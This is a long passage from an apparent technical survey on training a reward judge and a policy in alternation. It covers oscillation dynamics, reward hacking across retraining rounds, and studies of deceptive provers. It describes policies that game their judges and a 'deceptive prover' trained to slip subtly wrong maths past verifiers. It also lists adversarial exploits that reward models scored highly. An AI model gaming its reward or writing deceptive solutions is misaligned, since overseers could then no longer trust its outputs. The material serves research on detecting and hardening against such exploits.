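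If the two take turns, the judge's update uses the policy's new x. The pair now moves to (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.875) and (0.31, 1.03), and the quantity x² + y² − 0.5xy stays at exactly 1. These points lie on an ellipse around the solution, so the pair circles it for ever at a distance between 0.89 and 1.15. One circuit takes about 12 cycles. In each circuit, the answers start too long, the judge penalises length, the answers shrink past the expert's length, and the judge begins to reward length again.

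*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2020) proves for a wider class of games that simultaneous updates move away from the solution, while alternating updates stay bounded and cycle. In the xy game, the average position over many cycles approaches the solution. This is one reason to average a judge over time, as Bou and colleagues do with their slowly moving reward copy, although averaging a neural network's weights isn't guaranteed to approach the solution.

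Longer phases can undo the benefit of taking turns. While y is frozen, the slope for x doesn't change, so n updates with step size 0.5 have the same effect as one update with step size 0.5n. The pair stays bounded only if the product of the two sides' total step sizes is below 4. With four updates each, the product is 2 × 2 = 4, which reaches that limit. With five, it is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, and the distance from the solution eventually quadruples every cycle.

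If x and y are confined to the range from −1 to 1 and each side trains to convergence before switching, the two cycle through the four corners of the allowed square forever. Starting from (1, 0), the judge moves y to 1, the policy moves x to −1, the judge moves y to −1, and the policy moves x back to 1. Since xy is 1 at the end of every judge phase and −1 at the end of every policy phase, each side finishes its training with the best possible result, and a developer who watched only the rewards would see success in every phase.

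*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) found the same circling in a tiny generative adversarial network with one real data point, a generator that outputs one point, and a linear discriminator. Penalising the discriminator's slope made training converge near the solution.

The xy game describes adversarial loops in which each side's best direction depends mainly on the other's position. A language model has many features besides length, and some may settle while others circle. The swings that Cai and colleagues saw when training on poems look like this circling, but noisy judgements of poetry could also cause them.

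### Unequal speeds

A penalty on the judge can stop the circling. Suppose the judge maximises xy − y²/2 instead of xy. For a frozen x, the best y used to be infinitely large, and now it is simply x. If the judge trains to convergence every cycle and the policy takes one step of 0.5, then

new x = x − 0.5x

and the difference in length halves every cycle. The speeds matter here. If the policy also trains to convergence, with x confined to the range from −1 to 1, it jumps between −1 and 1 for ever. Slowing the judge down doesn't stop it.

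Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) developed this idea for image generators in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*. A local Nash equilibrium is a point where neither side can do better by making a small change alone. Their method gives the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates. The proof requires both rates to shrink over time, with the generator's shrinking faster, so that the discriminator can keep up. It also requires the discriminator to settle on a best response whenever the generator is frozen.

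The original xy game fails that last condition because y would grow without limit. Unequal speeds alone wouldn't help either, because whether x and y stay bounded depends on the product of their step sizes, not on which is larger.

### Optimistic updates

Another remedy changes the update rule. An optimistic update assumes that the slope will keep changing as it just did, and corrects for that in advance:

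new position = position − step size × (2 × current slope − previous slope)

For the side that maximises, the slope has the opposite sign. In the xy game without any penalty, starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.5, the three rules give these distances from the solution:

| Update rule | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 3.05 | 9.31 |
| Alternating | 0.98 | 1.14 |
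| Optimistic, both sides at once | 0.24 | 0.015 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applied optimistic updates to language models. Its system, APRM, trains a judge of single reasoning steps. A generator takes the place of the problem-solving policy and rewrites correct steps from maths solutions to make them wrong. A program compares each new step with the original, using symbolic and numerical checks, to decide whether it is wrong.

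The judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. The generator earns 1 for a wrong step that the judge accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the judge catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. On wrong steps, the generator's reward equals (1 − judge's reward)/2, so the two are exactly opposed, as in the xy game. But half of the judge's training examples are original, correct steps, and it earns reward for accepting those, so the generator can't make the judge reject everything.

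Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B, and each trains for five gradient updates while the other is frozen. Both train with a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output, each with a coefficient of 0.01. The judge's wrong examples come from past versions of the generator as well as the current one, so that it doesn't forget old errors.

### What the APRM proof covers

Juneja and colleagues offer a proof that such a game converges to a unique Nash equilibrium, with the distance to it shrinking by at least a constant factor per update. The proof relies on the penalties, which give each side a single best response to any fixed opponent. From this, they infer that the game as a whole moves both sides towards one point.

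That inference holds when the rewards are exactly opposed, but not for every game. Suppose each player's best choice is twice the other's latest choice. Each player always has a single best response, but when they take turns their choices go 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and never settle. APRM's rewards are not exactly opposed, because of the −1 for correct steps, so the proof must also show that the penalties outweigh any effect of this kind.

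The proof also assumes that each side chooses probabilities directly, whereas training changes a network's weights. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and says it doesn't claim to find the equilibrium. The proof also assumes that both sides update at once, while the experiment switches sides every five updates. In the xy game, the slope doesn't change while the opponent is frozen, so only the first of the five updates would differ from an ordinary one.

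The penalties are also weak. The paper proves that they keep the generator from collapsing onto a few outputs, but only in the sense that every output keeps some probability. With both coefficients at 0.01, an expected reward 0.1 higher than another output's multiplies an output's relative odds by about 150.

The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Juneja and colleagues used the trained judge to help GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, choose among possible next steps. The full method averaged 84.7% on three benchmarks. The average fell to 80.4% without the bonus for variety, 78.7% with ordinary updates instead of optimistic ones, and 77.9% with both changes. So the measures intended to stabilise training produced a better judge. This doesn't establish that the two sides settled, since a judge can be good while it is still changing.

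The paper's main comparison is with ReST-MCTS, which trains a judge on solutions found by tree search. The paper reports an average advantage of 3.4 points across five benchmarks and four solver models, but averaging the listed scores gives 2.3. For Gemma-3-27B, it gives averages of 85.2% and 72.6%, a gap of 12.6 points. No weighting of the benchmarks could produce that gap, because the largest gap on any one of them is 6.4 points. The claim that judges trained on fixed data lose their value with stronger solvers depends on the 12.6-point gap.

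The finished judge also worked as a reward. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH500 when trained with APRM's judge and the answer key together, compared with 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS judge and 80.0% with the answer key alone.

### When the judge is trained for accuracy

A judge trained on outside labels isn't the policy's opponent, so their loop isn't a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A better description has a leader and a follower:

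best judge for a policy = the judge with the lowest error on that policy's answers

policy's objective = average score of its answers under the best judge for it

Training a judge and a policy in alternation is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another. The policy's optimisation is the outer one, because its answers determine what the judge trains on. Each judge phase approximately solves the inner problem, and each policy phase takes some steps on the outer one.

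Such a loop can settle at the right place, but only if the policy phases are short enough. Suppose the best length for an answer is 300 words, and quality falls with the square of the distance from it:

quality = −(length − 300)²/2

The judge learns only one number, a reward per extra word. It learns this number from outside labels on answers of about the current length, so the number matches the local slope of true quality, which is 300 − length. In the next policy phase, the policy changes the length of its answers by a times that slope, where a is larger for a longer phase.

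| a | Start | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 3 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 400 | 350 | 325 |
| 1.5 | 500 | 200 | 350 | 275 |
| 2.0 | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 2.1 | 500 | 80 | 542 | 34 |

In every row, the judge learns the correct slope in each judge phase. With short phases, the policy in effect optimizes true quality directly, but with long ones it keeps following the slope that was correct at 500 words long after that slope has stopped being correct. The overshoot can then grow from cycle to cycle. Shortening the phases fixes this, unlike in the xy game, where alternating updates circle however short the phases are.

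The outside labels set the resting point at 300 words. If the loop's own labels favoured 600, the policy would come to rest at 600 by the same arithmetic.

Freezing the judge also leaves out part of the leader's problem, because the policy's update doesn't include how a change in the policy would change the judge. This is probably good, because if the update included this effect, the policy could gain reward by writing answers that train the next judge to be lenient.

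### When both sides share a goal

Alternation is safest when both sides maximise the same quantity. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, Rubric-ARM, which consists of a rubric writer and a scorer (the paper calls the scorer the judge). Both are used to train the policy, but the policy itself isn't part of the alternation. The rubric writer reads a prompt and lists criteria, and the scorer uses them to choose between two answers. Both get a reward of 1 if the choice matches a known preference and 0 if it doesn't, though the scorer also gets a reward for its format.

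In an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues compare this to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden variables and refitting a model to them. If no phase lowered the shared accuracy, it would have to level off, because it can't exceed 100%. Real updates are noisy, though, and can lower it.

Alternating training can level off below the best result. Suppose accuracy is 80% when the writer puts the most important criterion first and the scorer gives the first criterion the most weight. Accuracy would be 90% if both used the last position, and 50% if they used different positions. At 80%, a change by either one alone would lower accuracy to 50%, so training them in turns leaves them at 80%.

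The paper's main argument for alternating concerns noise in the updates. If p is the probability that the scorer chooses correctly with a given rubric, the variance of each side's gradient is

scorer, with the rubric fixed: p(1 − p) × (size of scorer's gradient)²

rubric writer: average of p(1 − p) × (size of writer's gradient)² + variation between rubrics

Xu and colleagues prove that the rubric writer's variance is larger early in training, provided its gradient isn't much smaller than the scorer's. They conclude that the scorer should train first, on rubrics that the system generates once and reuses.

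This theorem compares the two phases with each other. It doesn't compare alternating with simultaneous updates, although the paper presents alternation as the cure for the instability of simultaneous training. The comparison is also uneven, because the scorer's variance leaves out the effect of which rubric the system happened to save, while the writer's includes the variation between rubrics. Reusing a rubric makes the updates more consistent, but a poor rubric still produces poor updates.

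An experiment gives some support for training the scorer first. Over ten benchmarks, the system averaged 74.8% with this order and 72.4% with the rubric writer first. Most of the difference comes from one test of precise instruction-following, where training the rubric writer first lowered the score from 41.9% to 24.4%. On the other nine, the average drop was 0.8 points. The ablations include no run that updates both at the same time.

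### Updating both on every batch

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, take the opposite view of simultaneous training. Their system, ECHO, trains a policy alongside a critic that writes comments on its attempts. An outside reward model scores the policy's first attempt, the critic writes several comments on it, and the policy makes a new attempt with each comment in view. The policy's reward is the score of the new attempt. The critic's reward depends on the improvement:

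reward = log((1 − first score + η) / (1 − new score + η))

Here η is a small constant. The critic's output never becomes the policy's reward, so the policy gains nothing by misleading the critic. The critic and the policy both do better when the new attempt scores higher, and both update on every batch.

The logarithm is meant to give more credit for improving an attempt that is already good, but it probably shifts effort towards nearly correct attempts much less than intended. With η at 0.01, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.61, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.06. But every comment in a group concerns the same first attempt, so when GRPO subtracts the group mean, the first score cancels out. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes most of the difference in scale between groups. The formula still changes how rewards compare within a group.

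Across four environments, including online shopping and simulated household tasks, Qwen3-4B averaged 77.9 with ECHO and 70.6 with ordinary GRPO, while Qwen2.5-7B averaged 79.0 and 74.1. The largest gain was on a search task, where Qwen3-4B rose from 33.3 to 47.3. These comparisons show that having a trained critic helps, but they don't test how often to update it. Li and colleagues also report that a frozen critic's comments became less useful as the policy improved, which favours retraining it, though a critic updated every 20 batches might have done just as well.

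### A limit on the judge's mistakes

A policy that keeps changing could in principle keep finding new ways to fool the judge. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, work out when this must end. Their verifier marks the first wrong step in a solution, and an expert then reveals the right answer. The verifier can make two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong step or rejecting a correct one.

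The analysis assumes that some verifier in a known collection always agrees with the expert. The simplest method keeps every verifier that has matched the expert's answers so far and takes their majority vote. Each time the majority is wrong, the method removes at least half of them. A collection of 1,024 verifiers therefore allows at most ten mistakes, regardless of which solutions arrive or in what order.

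Accepting a wrong step is often the worse mistake, because the following steps build on it. A verifier can avoid it by rejecting whatever any remaining candidate would reject, but it may then reject a great many correct steps. The formula in Balcan and colleagues gives these limits for 1,024 candidates:

| Wrong steps the verifier may accept | Limit on mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
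| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

Permitting a single acceptance of a wrong step cuts the limit from 1,023 to 44.

These limits hold even if the generator adapts its solutions to the verifier's verdicts, so the loop doesn't have to settle. But they hold only if the verifier never forgets a correction. A neural network can forget, which is another reason to store the policy's old answers, as APRM and RARO do.

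Balcan and colleagues also show how a good verifier can improve a weak generator without changing its weights. If each step has a 50% chance of being correct, a ten-step solution is entirely correct about 0.1% of the time. With a perfect verifier that checks every step and allows up to ten tries at each, this rises to about 99%. With a learned verifier, the rate of wrong solutions depends on how often it accepts wrong steps.

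Their analysis also supports on-policy data. A verifier trained only on records of the generator working with the expert may later reject a correct step, which the expert would never do. The generator may then respond with something that none of the records contain. In their worst case, the verifier accepts wrong steps at a higher rate than with interactive training, by a factor that grows with the complexity of the collection.

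The result on improving a generator assumes that the generator's weights are fixed. The limit on mistakes would also hold for a policy in training, but only if an expert labelled its solutions throughout and the collection of verifiers included a perfect one. Nobody can confirm that it does when the verifier is a neural network grading open-ended answers.

### Schedules in practice

Published schedules differ widely:

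| System | Schedule | Source of the labels or reward for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Both on every batch | Change in an outside model's score |
| *RL Tango* | 3 policy updates, then 1 judge update | Answer key |
| Juneja and colleagues | 5 updates each | Program that checks against a correct step |
| Sarr's best setting without outside labels | 10 policy updates, then 1 judge update | The loop itself |
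| *EvoLM* | 50 updates each | Newer and older answers from the policy |
| Xu and colleagues | Three rounds, with a new part of the data in each | Known preferences |

Few experiments vary the schedule and hold everything else fixed. *EvoLM* compared phase lengths, but the results were inconclusive. It always gave the judge and the policy the same number of updates, so it can't show which should get fewer.

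The evidence conflicts on how often each should update. Heusel and colleagues' theory favours a fast judge, and Goodfellow and colleagues also allowed several discriminator updates for each generator update. But Sarr's toy loop did better when the judge updated a tenth as often as the policy, and *RL Tango* updates its judge a third as often as its policy.

Some of the conflict comes from differences in the labels. In an adversarial loop, the judge's score is a useful guide only while the judge is close to its best response to the current policy, so the judge needs to keep up with the policy. In Sarr's loop, the labels carry the judge's own errors and each extra update can amplify them, so updating the judge less often limits the damage. With an answer key, more frequent updates should bring the judge closer to the truth, and the main reasons to update less often are cost and noise.

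Even in an adversarial loop, the judge can get too far ahead of the policy, which is why Bou and colleagues sometimes skip the judge's updates. Heusel and colleagues' theory concerns a generator that receives a gradient directly from the discriminator. A language policy learns only from the differences between scores, so it loses its signal sooner than the generator would when the scores are all near zero.

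The number of updates is also a poor measure of how fast each model learns. *RL Tango* uses its update ratio to make up for a policy that learned more slowly, while Heusel and colleagues changed the learning rates. Even with equal numbers of updates, the judge may learn faster or slower than the policy, depending on learning rates, batch sizes and how much each model has left to learn.

How far each side moves in a phase would be a more comparable measure than the number of updates. For the policy, this could be the KL divergence between its answer distributions at the start and end of the phase, and for the judge, the average change in its scores on a fixed set of answers. In the length example, the number of updates mattered only because it affected how far the policy moved, so a developer could end each phase at a chosen distance instead of after a chosen number of updates. The right distance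 would still depend on how far from its training answers the judge stays accurate, which developers can measure only with outside labels.

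## Do repeated rounds remove the exploits, or replace them?

Suppose a judge scores three styles of solution. Honest solutions have a true quality of 0.6, and the judge scores them correctly. Style A includes a claim that the result has passed a check, and style B includes a citation of an impressive but irrelevant theorem. Both have a true quality of 0.2, but the judge scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.8, and lowers each score to 0.2 only after training against that style. In each policy phase, the policy switches to the style with the highest score.

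| Policy phase | Judge retrained on the latest answers only | True quality | Judge retrained on all past answers | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Style A (scores 0.9) | 0.2 | Style A (scores 0.9) | 0.2 |
| 2 | Style B (scores 0.8) | 0.2 | Style B (scores 0.8) | 0.2 |
| 3 | Style A (scores 0.9) | 0.2 | Honest (scores 0.6) | 0.6 |
| 4 | Style B (scores 0.8) | 0.2 | Honest (scores 0.6) | 0.6 |

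When the first judge learns to mark down B, its training data no longer contain A, so A's score returns to 0.9. The policy therefore alternates between the two flaws forever, rather like the players in the xy game. Every judge phase still looks like a success, because the policy's current style always drops to a score of 0.2. The judge that keeps all its past data continues to score both flaws at 0.2, and the policy settles on the honest solution after two rounds of retraining.

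With more flaws, the outcome depends on how many the judge can penalize at once. Suppose m flawed styles outscore the honest one unless the judge penalizes them, and it penalizes only the last k flaws it trained against. If k is smaller than m, some flaw the judge no longer penalizes always outscores the honest solution. Otherwise, the policy produces honest solutions after m rounds. Even then, the judge's training data has to keep the old examples, because the policy's new answers no longer contain those flaws.

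A real judge may generalise, so that training against A also lowers B's score and fewer rounds are needed. It may also learn so narrowly that a slightly reworded version of A scores 0.9 again, in which case m is effectively unlimited and no amount of memory will help.

### Keeping the old comparisons

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) cure overoptimisation, postpone it or bring it back in other forms. In their experiments, a gold judge with 7 billion weights stood in for the humans.

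The policy, Pythia-410M, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 general instructions, and the gold judge picked the better one. A new judge with 70 million weights learned from these comparisons, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. The experiment ran for four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, though one configuration had only four seeds. Each new judge started from the same initial weights, so it could learn about earlier exploits only from the data.

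By the fourth round, one version of the judge trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, another on 1,000 sampled from all four rounds, and a third on all 4,000. All three did much better than a single round. The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200, while the fourth-round policies stayed above zero even at high divergences. Keeping all 4,000 comparisons worked best, and its advantage was clearest at divergences between 50 and 200.

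Keeping the comparisons from all four rounds probably helped mostly because it gave the judge four times as much data, which is also how Wolf and colleagues explain it. A judge trained on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all four rounds had examples of every round's exploits, yet it did only slightly better than one trained on the latest 1,000. Making sure that the sample covered each instruction exactly once made little further difference. Gao and colleagues' judges also did poorly with so few comparisons, so a judge with 1,000 had a lot to gain from more data. A cleaner test would train one judge on 4,000 comparisons of the latest answers and another on 4,000 spread over all the rounds.

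RARO supports replaying old answers more directly, because its policy did clearly worse without a store of them. But RARO's judge keeps its weights and updates on every batch, so it has more chances to forget than a judge that starts afresh four times.

A developer can also keep the old judges instead of the old data. In the worked example, there are three judges by the third policy phase if each trained only on the latest answers:

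| | Initial judge | After training against A | After training against B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Style B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Style A still wins on the average score, but the honest solution wins on the lowest score, because a flawed answer then has to fool every judge. Wolf and colleagues tried both rules, and also averaged the judges' weights. With 70-million-weight judges, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using the newest judge alone. With 160-million-weight judges, using the average or the lowest score gave the largest improvements and came close to the result from keeping all the comparisons. Both rules require every old judge to score every answer during policy training.

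### Where the policy starts each round

In the worked example, the policy can return to honest solutions as soon as they score highest, but real training can only reinforce answers the policy still writes. If nearly all its answers are exploits by the end of the last policy phase, a corrected judge has few good answers to reward.

Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each policy phase. The policy could restart from the original model, continue from the last round's policy, or start somewhere in between:

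new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × last policy

Here the formula averages the two models' weights. An η of 1 means continuing from the last policy.

Restarting from the original model was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the last round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted but sampled comparisons in the same way improved every round, so the difference came from the starting point. Starting between the original model and the last round's policy gave steady improvement on average, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. This method worked better with the larger judge.

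The paper's introduction describes the gain from keeping all the comparisons as dramatic. That gain is relative to runs that both sampled their comparisons and continued from the last policy, and continuing from the last policy seems to explain most of their worse results.

Bai and colleagues also trained new policies instead of continuing the old ones. *RL Tango*, *EvoLM* and most other recent loops continue from the current policy, which was the worst option here. But they switch between policy and judge after 3 or 50 updates, which gives the policy less time to lose its good answers. The drawback of restarting is that each round discards what the policy has learned, so only the judge improves from one round to the next.

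Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whichever options the researchers chose. They also put the two judges' scores on a common scale and compared the distributions, which moved apart again at high KL divergences in every round. The judges could disagree more than this comparison shows, because it doesn't account for which score belongs to which answer, and a judge could rank answers wrongly but still produce the right spread of scores.

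These results measure how much overoptimisation remained but don't identify the exploits behind it. The fourth-round policy might have been using a weaker form of the first round's exploit or a new exploit. Wolf and colleagues also used the same gold judge for training and testing, so an exploit that fooled the gold judge would have counted as an improvement.

By a definition borrowed from earlier theory, such a loop is finished when the judge is "performatively stable", meaning that retraining it on the answers of a policy trained against it gives back the same judge. The theory guarantees convergence to such a judge only if small changes in the judge cause small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning usually breaks this condition, because a small change in the scores can make a different answer the best one. Even a stable judge would be safe only against the kind of policy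 training used in the loop, and a more thorough search could still find errors in its scores.

### Exploits that get harder to see

In an older experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched harder for exploits by training a policy to deceive the judge. They used school maths problems with known answers. Depending on its prompt, a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family had to write either correct solutions (as the "helpful prover") or incorrect ones (as the "deceptive prover") that convinced the judge. The judge, which they call the verifier, was a much smaller model that learned from the answer key.

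The team wanted legible solutions, meaning ones that a reader can check. A prover trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. The team hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check.

Let V be the judge's score for a solution minus the average for the batch. The prover's reward was

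- V, if V is positive and the solution suits the prover's role
- −V, if V is positive and it does not
- −1, if V is zero or negative

The deceptive prover receives a reward of 0.5 for a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average, and −0.5 for a right solution with the same score. A prover in either role receives −1 for an unconvincing solution.

Each round, the team trained a fresh judge on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They then froze the judge and trained the prover against it, starting again from the prover's original weights. Only the mixture of solutions carried over, so any improvement between rounds came from training the judge on earlier provers' solutions. The amount of judge training stayed constant, which avoids the problem of growing data in Wolf and colleagues' comparison.

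With each round, the deceptive prover needed more updates to fool the judge. This might have been a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful prover, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate, purely deceptive attackers. These attackers also took longer to fool the judge in later rounds. Against a judge with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining computation, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 updates. A judge with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation remained exploitable until round 4.

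Training worked only for a limited range of judge sizes. A judge with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, though they had not tuned the settings for each size. At one size, they had tuned the mixture of past solutions by checking whether robustness increased from round to round, so the increase at that size is less surprising.

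In this experiment, retraining also removed the obvious exploits and left subtler ones. A successful deceptive solution from early in round 1 answers a question about lemonade sales by speculating about the meaning of the word "lemonade". One from late in round 3 works out how much paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet, at 400 square feet per gallon. It sets out every step properly but gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. In GPT-4's ratings of small portions of the solutions, the average portion became more valid over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution remained clearly flawed.

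### What the prover-verifier game did for human checkers

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. After the team excluded four people who did no better than chance, nearly 16,000 judgements remained. The contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often right.

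Kirchner and colleagues also report that people became worse at spotting the deceptive prover's errors. That would mean the training produced flaws that got past people as well as the judge. But the evidence comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could also explain the decline. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

The helpful prover remained less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids most of this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that the judge can check it. Together, the two models solved 56.9% of test problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. A prover trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' solved 22.3%. The deceptive model again needed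 more updates to fool the judge in the second round than in the first, but the study included no test with human readers.

### Robust against what?

Kirchner and colleagues define the absence of exploits as soundness, meaning that the judge rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. They prove that the judge is sound, and a helpful prover is always right and always accepted, exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the judge commits to its scores first and the provers respond as well as they can. The proof lets a prover be any mapping from problems to solutions, but a language model can't represent every such mapping. Nobody can check every wrong solution either, so in practice soundness means that the judge has survived the attacks someone has tried.

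How much retraining improved the judge's robustness depended heavily on the attack. In one variation, the prover had no assigned role and its whole reward was the judge's score, as in an ordinary loop. Each round ran until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. The team then added labelled solutions from every stage of that collapse to the judge's training data. The collapse generally took longer in later rounds, so retraining did make the judge harder to overoptimise. Against deceptive provers, however, the same judges became more robust only some of the time. A judge can therefore become resistant to the exploits that an ordinary policy tends to find and remain open to others.

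Another variation gave the prover a fixed penalty whenever a solution did not suit its role. The number of updates needed to fool the judge fell between rounds 1 and 3, then rose again. The two provers had developed different styles, so the judge could get most labels right by recognising which prover wrote the solution. A very small classifier could tell the two apart throughout this version. In the successful version, it could do so at the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last. More rounds therefore help only if the deceptive examples resemble honest ones closely enough that the judge has to check the mathematics.

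### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Go is a harder test because the rules decide the winner, so the labels are never wrong. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beats it by exploiting one weakness. KataGo surrounds a small enemy group with a ring of stones, wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, and loses it. The adversary is otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

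KataGo's network evaluates Go positions rather than text, but like a judge in this kind of training, it is frozen while the adversary trains against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether alternating attack and defence would remove the blind spot. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it consistently beat the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. Then the adversary trained against the new, frozen KataGo.

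KataGo's training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. With a modest amount of search, the final version lost only a few per cent of its games to any of the earlier adversaries, so by the standard of the worked example it should have been safe.

The final version of KataGo could still be exploited. The ninth adversary, trained against that version, won 42% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that had seen none of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended KataGo.

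With 4,096 positions per move, KataGo lost only 4% of games to the new adversary, while the undefended version had lost 97% to the original one. The defence therefore worked much better when KataGo could search more, though the ninth adversary shows that search did not protect it completely. At 256 positions per move, even after nine rounds of defence, the new adversary was winning over 60% of games sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended program.

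All these adversaries attacked a ring of stones, varying its size, its position and the stones inside it. People can defend against every variation in much the same way, but KataGo apparently learned each one separately. As with the reworded style A, remembering every past exploit doesn't help because the next one is slightly different.

Meanwhile, KataGo's developer had been adding ring positions to the program's official training. Tseng and colleagues beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, with KataGo searching 512 positions per move, by using an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The developer then added examples of this trick and of newer ring attacks to the training. Another ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. A Go program that the researchers built on a different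 network architecture was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

The Go results could overstate or understate the problem for language models. The Go adversary trained for hundreds of GPU-days solely to beat one opponent, whereas an ordinary policy starts from reasonable answers and often has a KL penalty to keep it near them, so it may never search as hard for an exploit. But judges of language have noisier labels and a far larger range of possible answers to grade. Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, since each known attack took little computation to defend against. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation in their loop as learning to resist them.

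### Training a policy to find the judge's errors

Deliberate searches of this kind are possible for language judges without an answer key. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe Adv-RM, a method from the chip company NVIDIA and Georgia Tech. It trains an adversarial policy to write answers that one judge rates highly and a second judge rates very poorly. If the first judge's score beats its average for ordinary answers to the same question, the reward is

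reward = first judge's score − λ × second judge's score

An answer that fails this test earns less than any answer that passes it. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so most of the reward comes from a low second score. When they weighted the two scores equally, the attack's success rate dropped from 93% to 16%.

Human annotators checked the attack on three leading reward models by comparing 50 pairs of answers for each, and confirmed that it had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

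An ordinary policy finds far fewer errors like these. In a separate test with a gold judge, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the optimal duration. Its answers fooled the judge about 8% of the time, compared with 100% for the adversarial policy. Many of the overtrained policy's answers were still good, with minor faults such as too much formatting. A judge retrained only on such a policy's answers would therefore get few examples of clear exploits.

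To harden the judge, Adv-RM pairs each adversarial answer with an ordinary one and automatically labels the ordinary one as better. It adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons and trains a new judge from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained against the hardened judge kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps before they got worse. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that the policy phase could safely run longer. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

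The method takes 672 GPU-hours, about three times the 224 needed for standard RLHF. Training one adversarial policy takes 192 GPU-hours and training one judge takes 32, so each round of hardening takes as much compute as a standard run.

Adv-RM also steers away from errors that the two judges share. If λ is 10 and both judges wrongly give an answer a score of 3, the reward is 3 − 30, or −27. An answer that scores 1 from the first judge and −1 from the second earns 1 + 10, or 11. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that all the judges overrate. In the test with the gold judge, the two judges had the same base model and the same data and differed only in the order of the examples, so they probably shared many errors. When the attack stops working after two rounds, any remaining exploits are ones this search can't find.

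### Hardening against several attacks at once

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) examined whether resistance to one attack carries over to another in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They studied reward models and two kinds of search-engine model, all of which score text. Their attacks edit an existing text instead of writing a new one. Three repeatedly change a rejected answer, for up to 512 steps, until it outscores the preferred answer. The fourth inserts an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and succeeds if the score rises.

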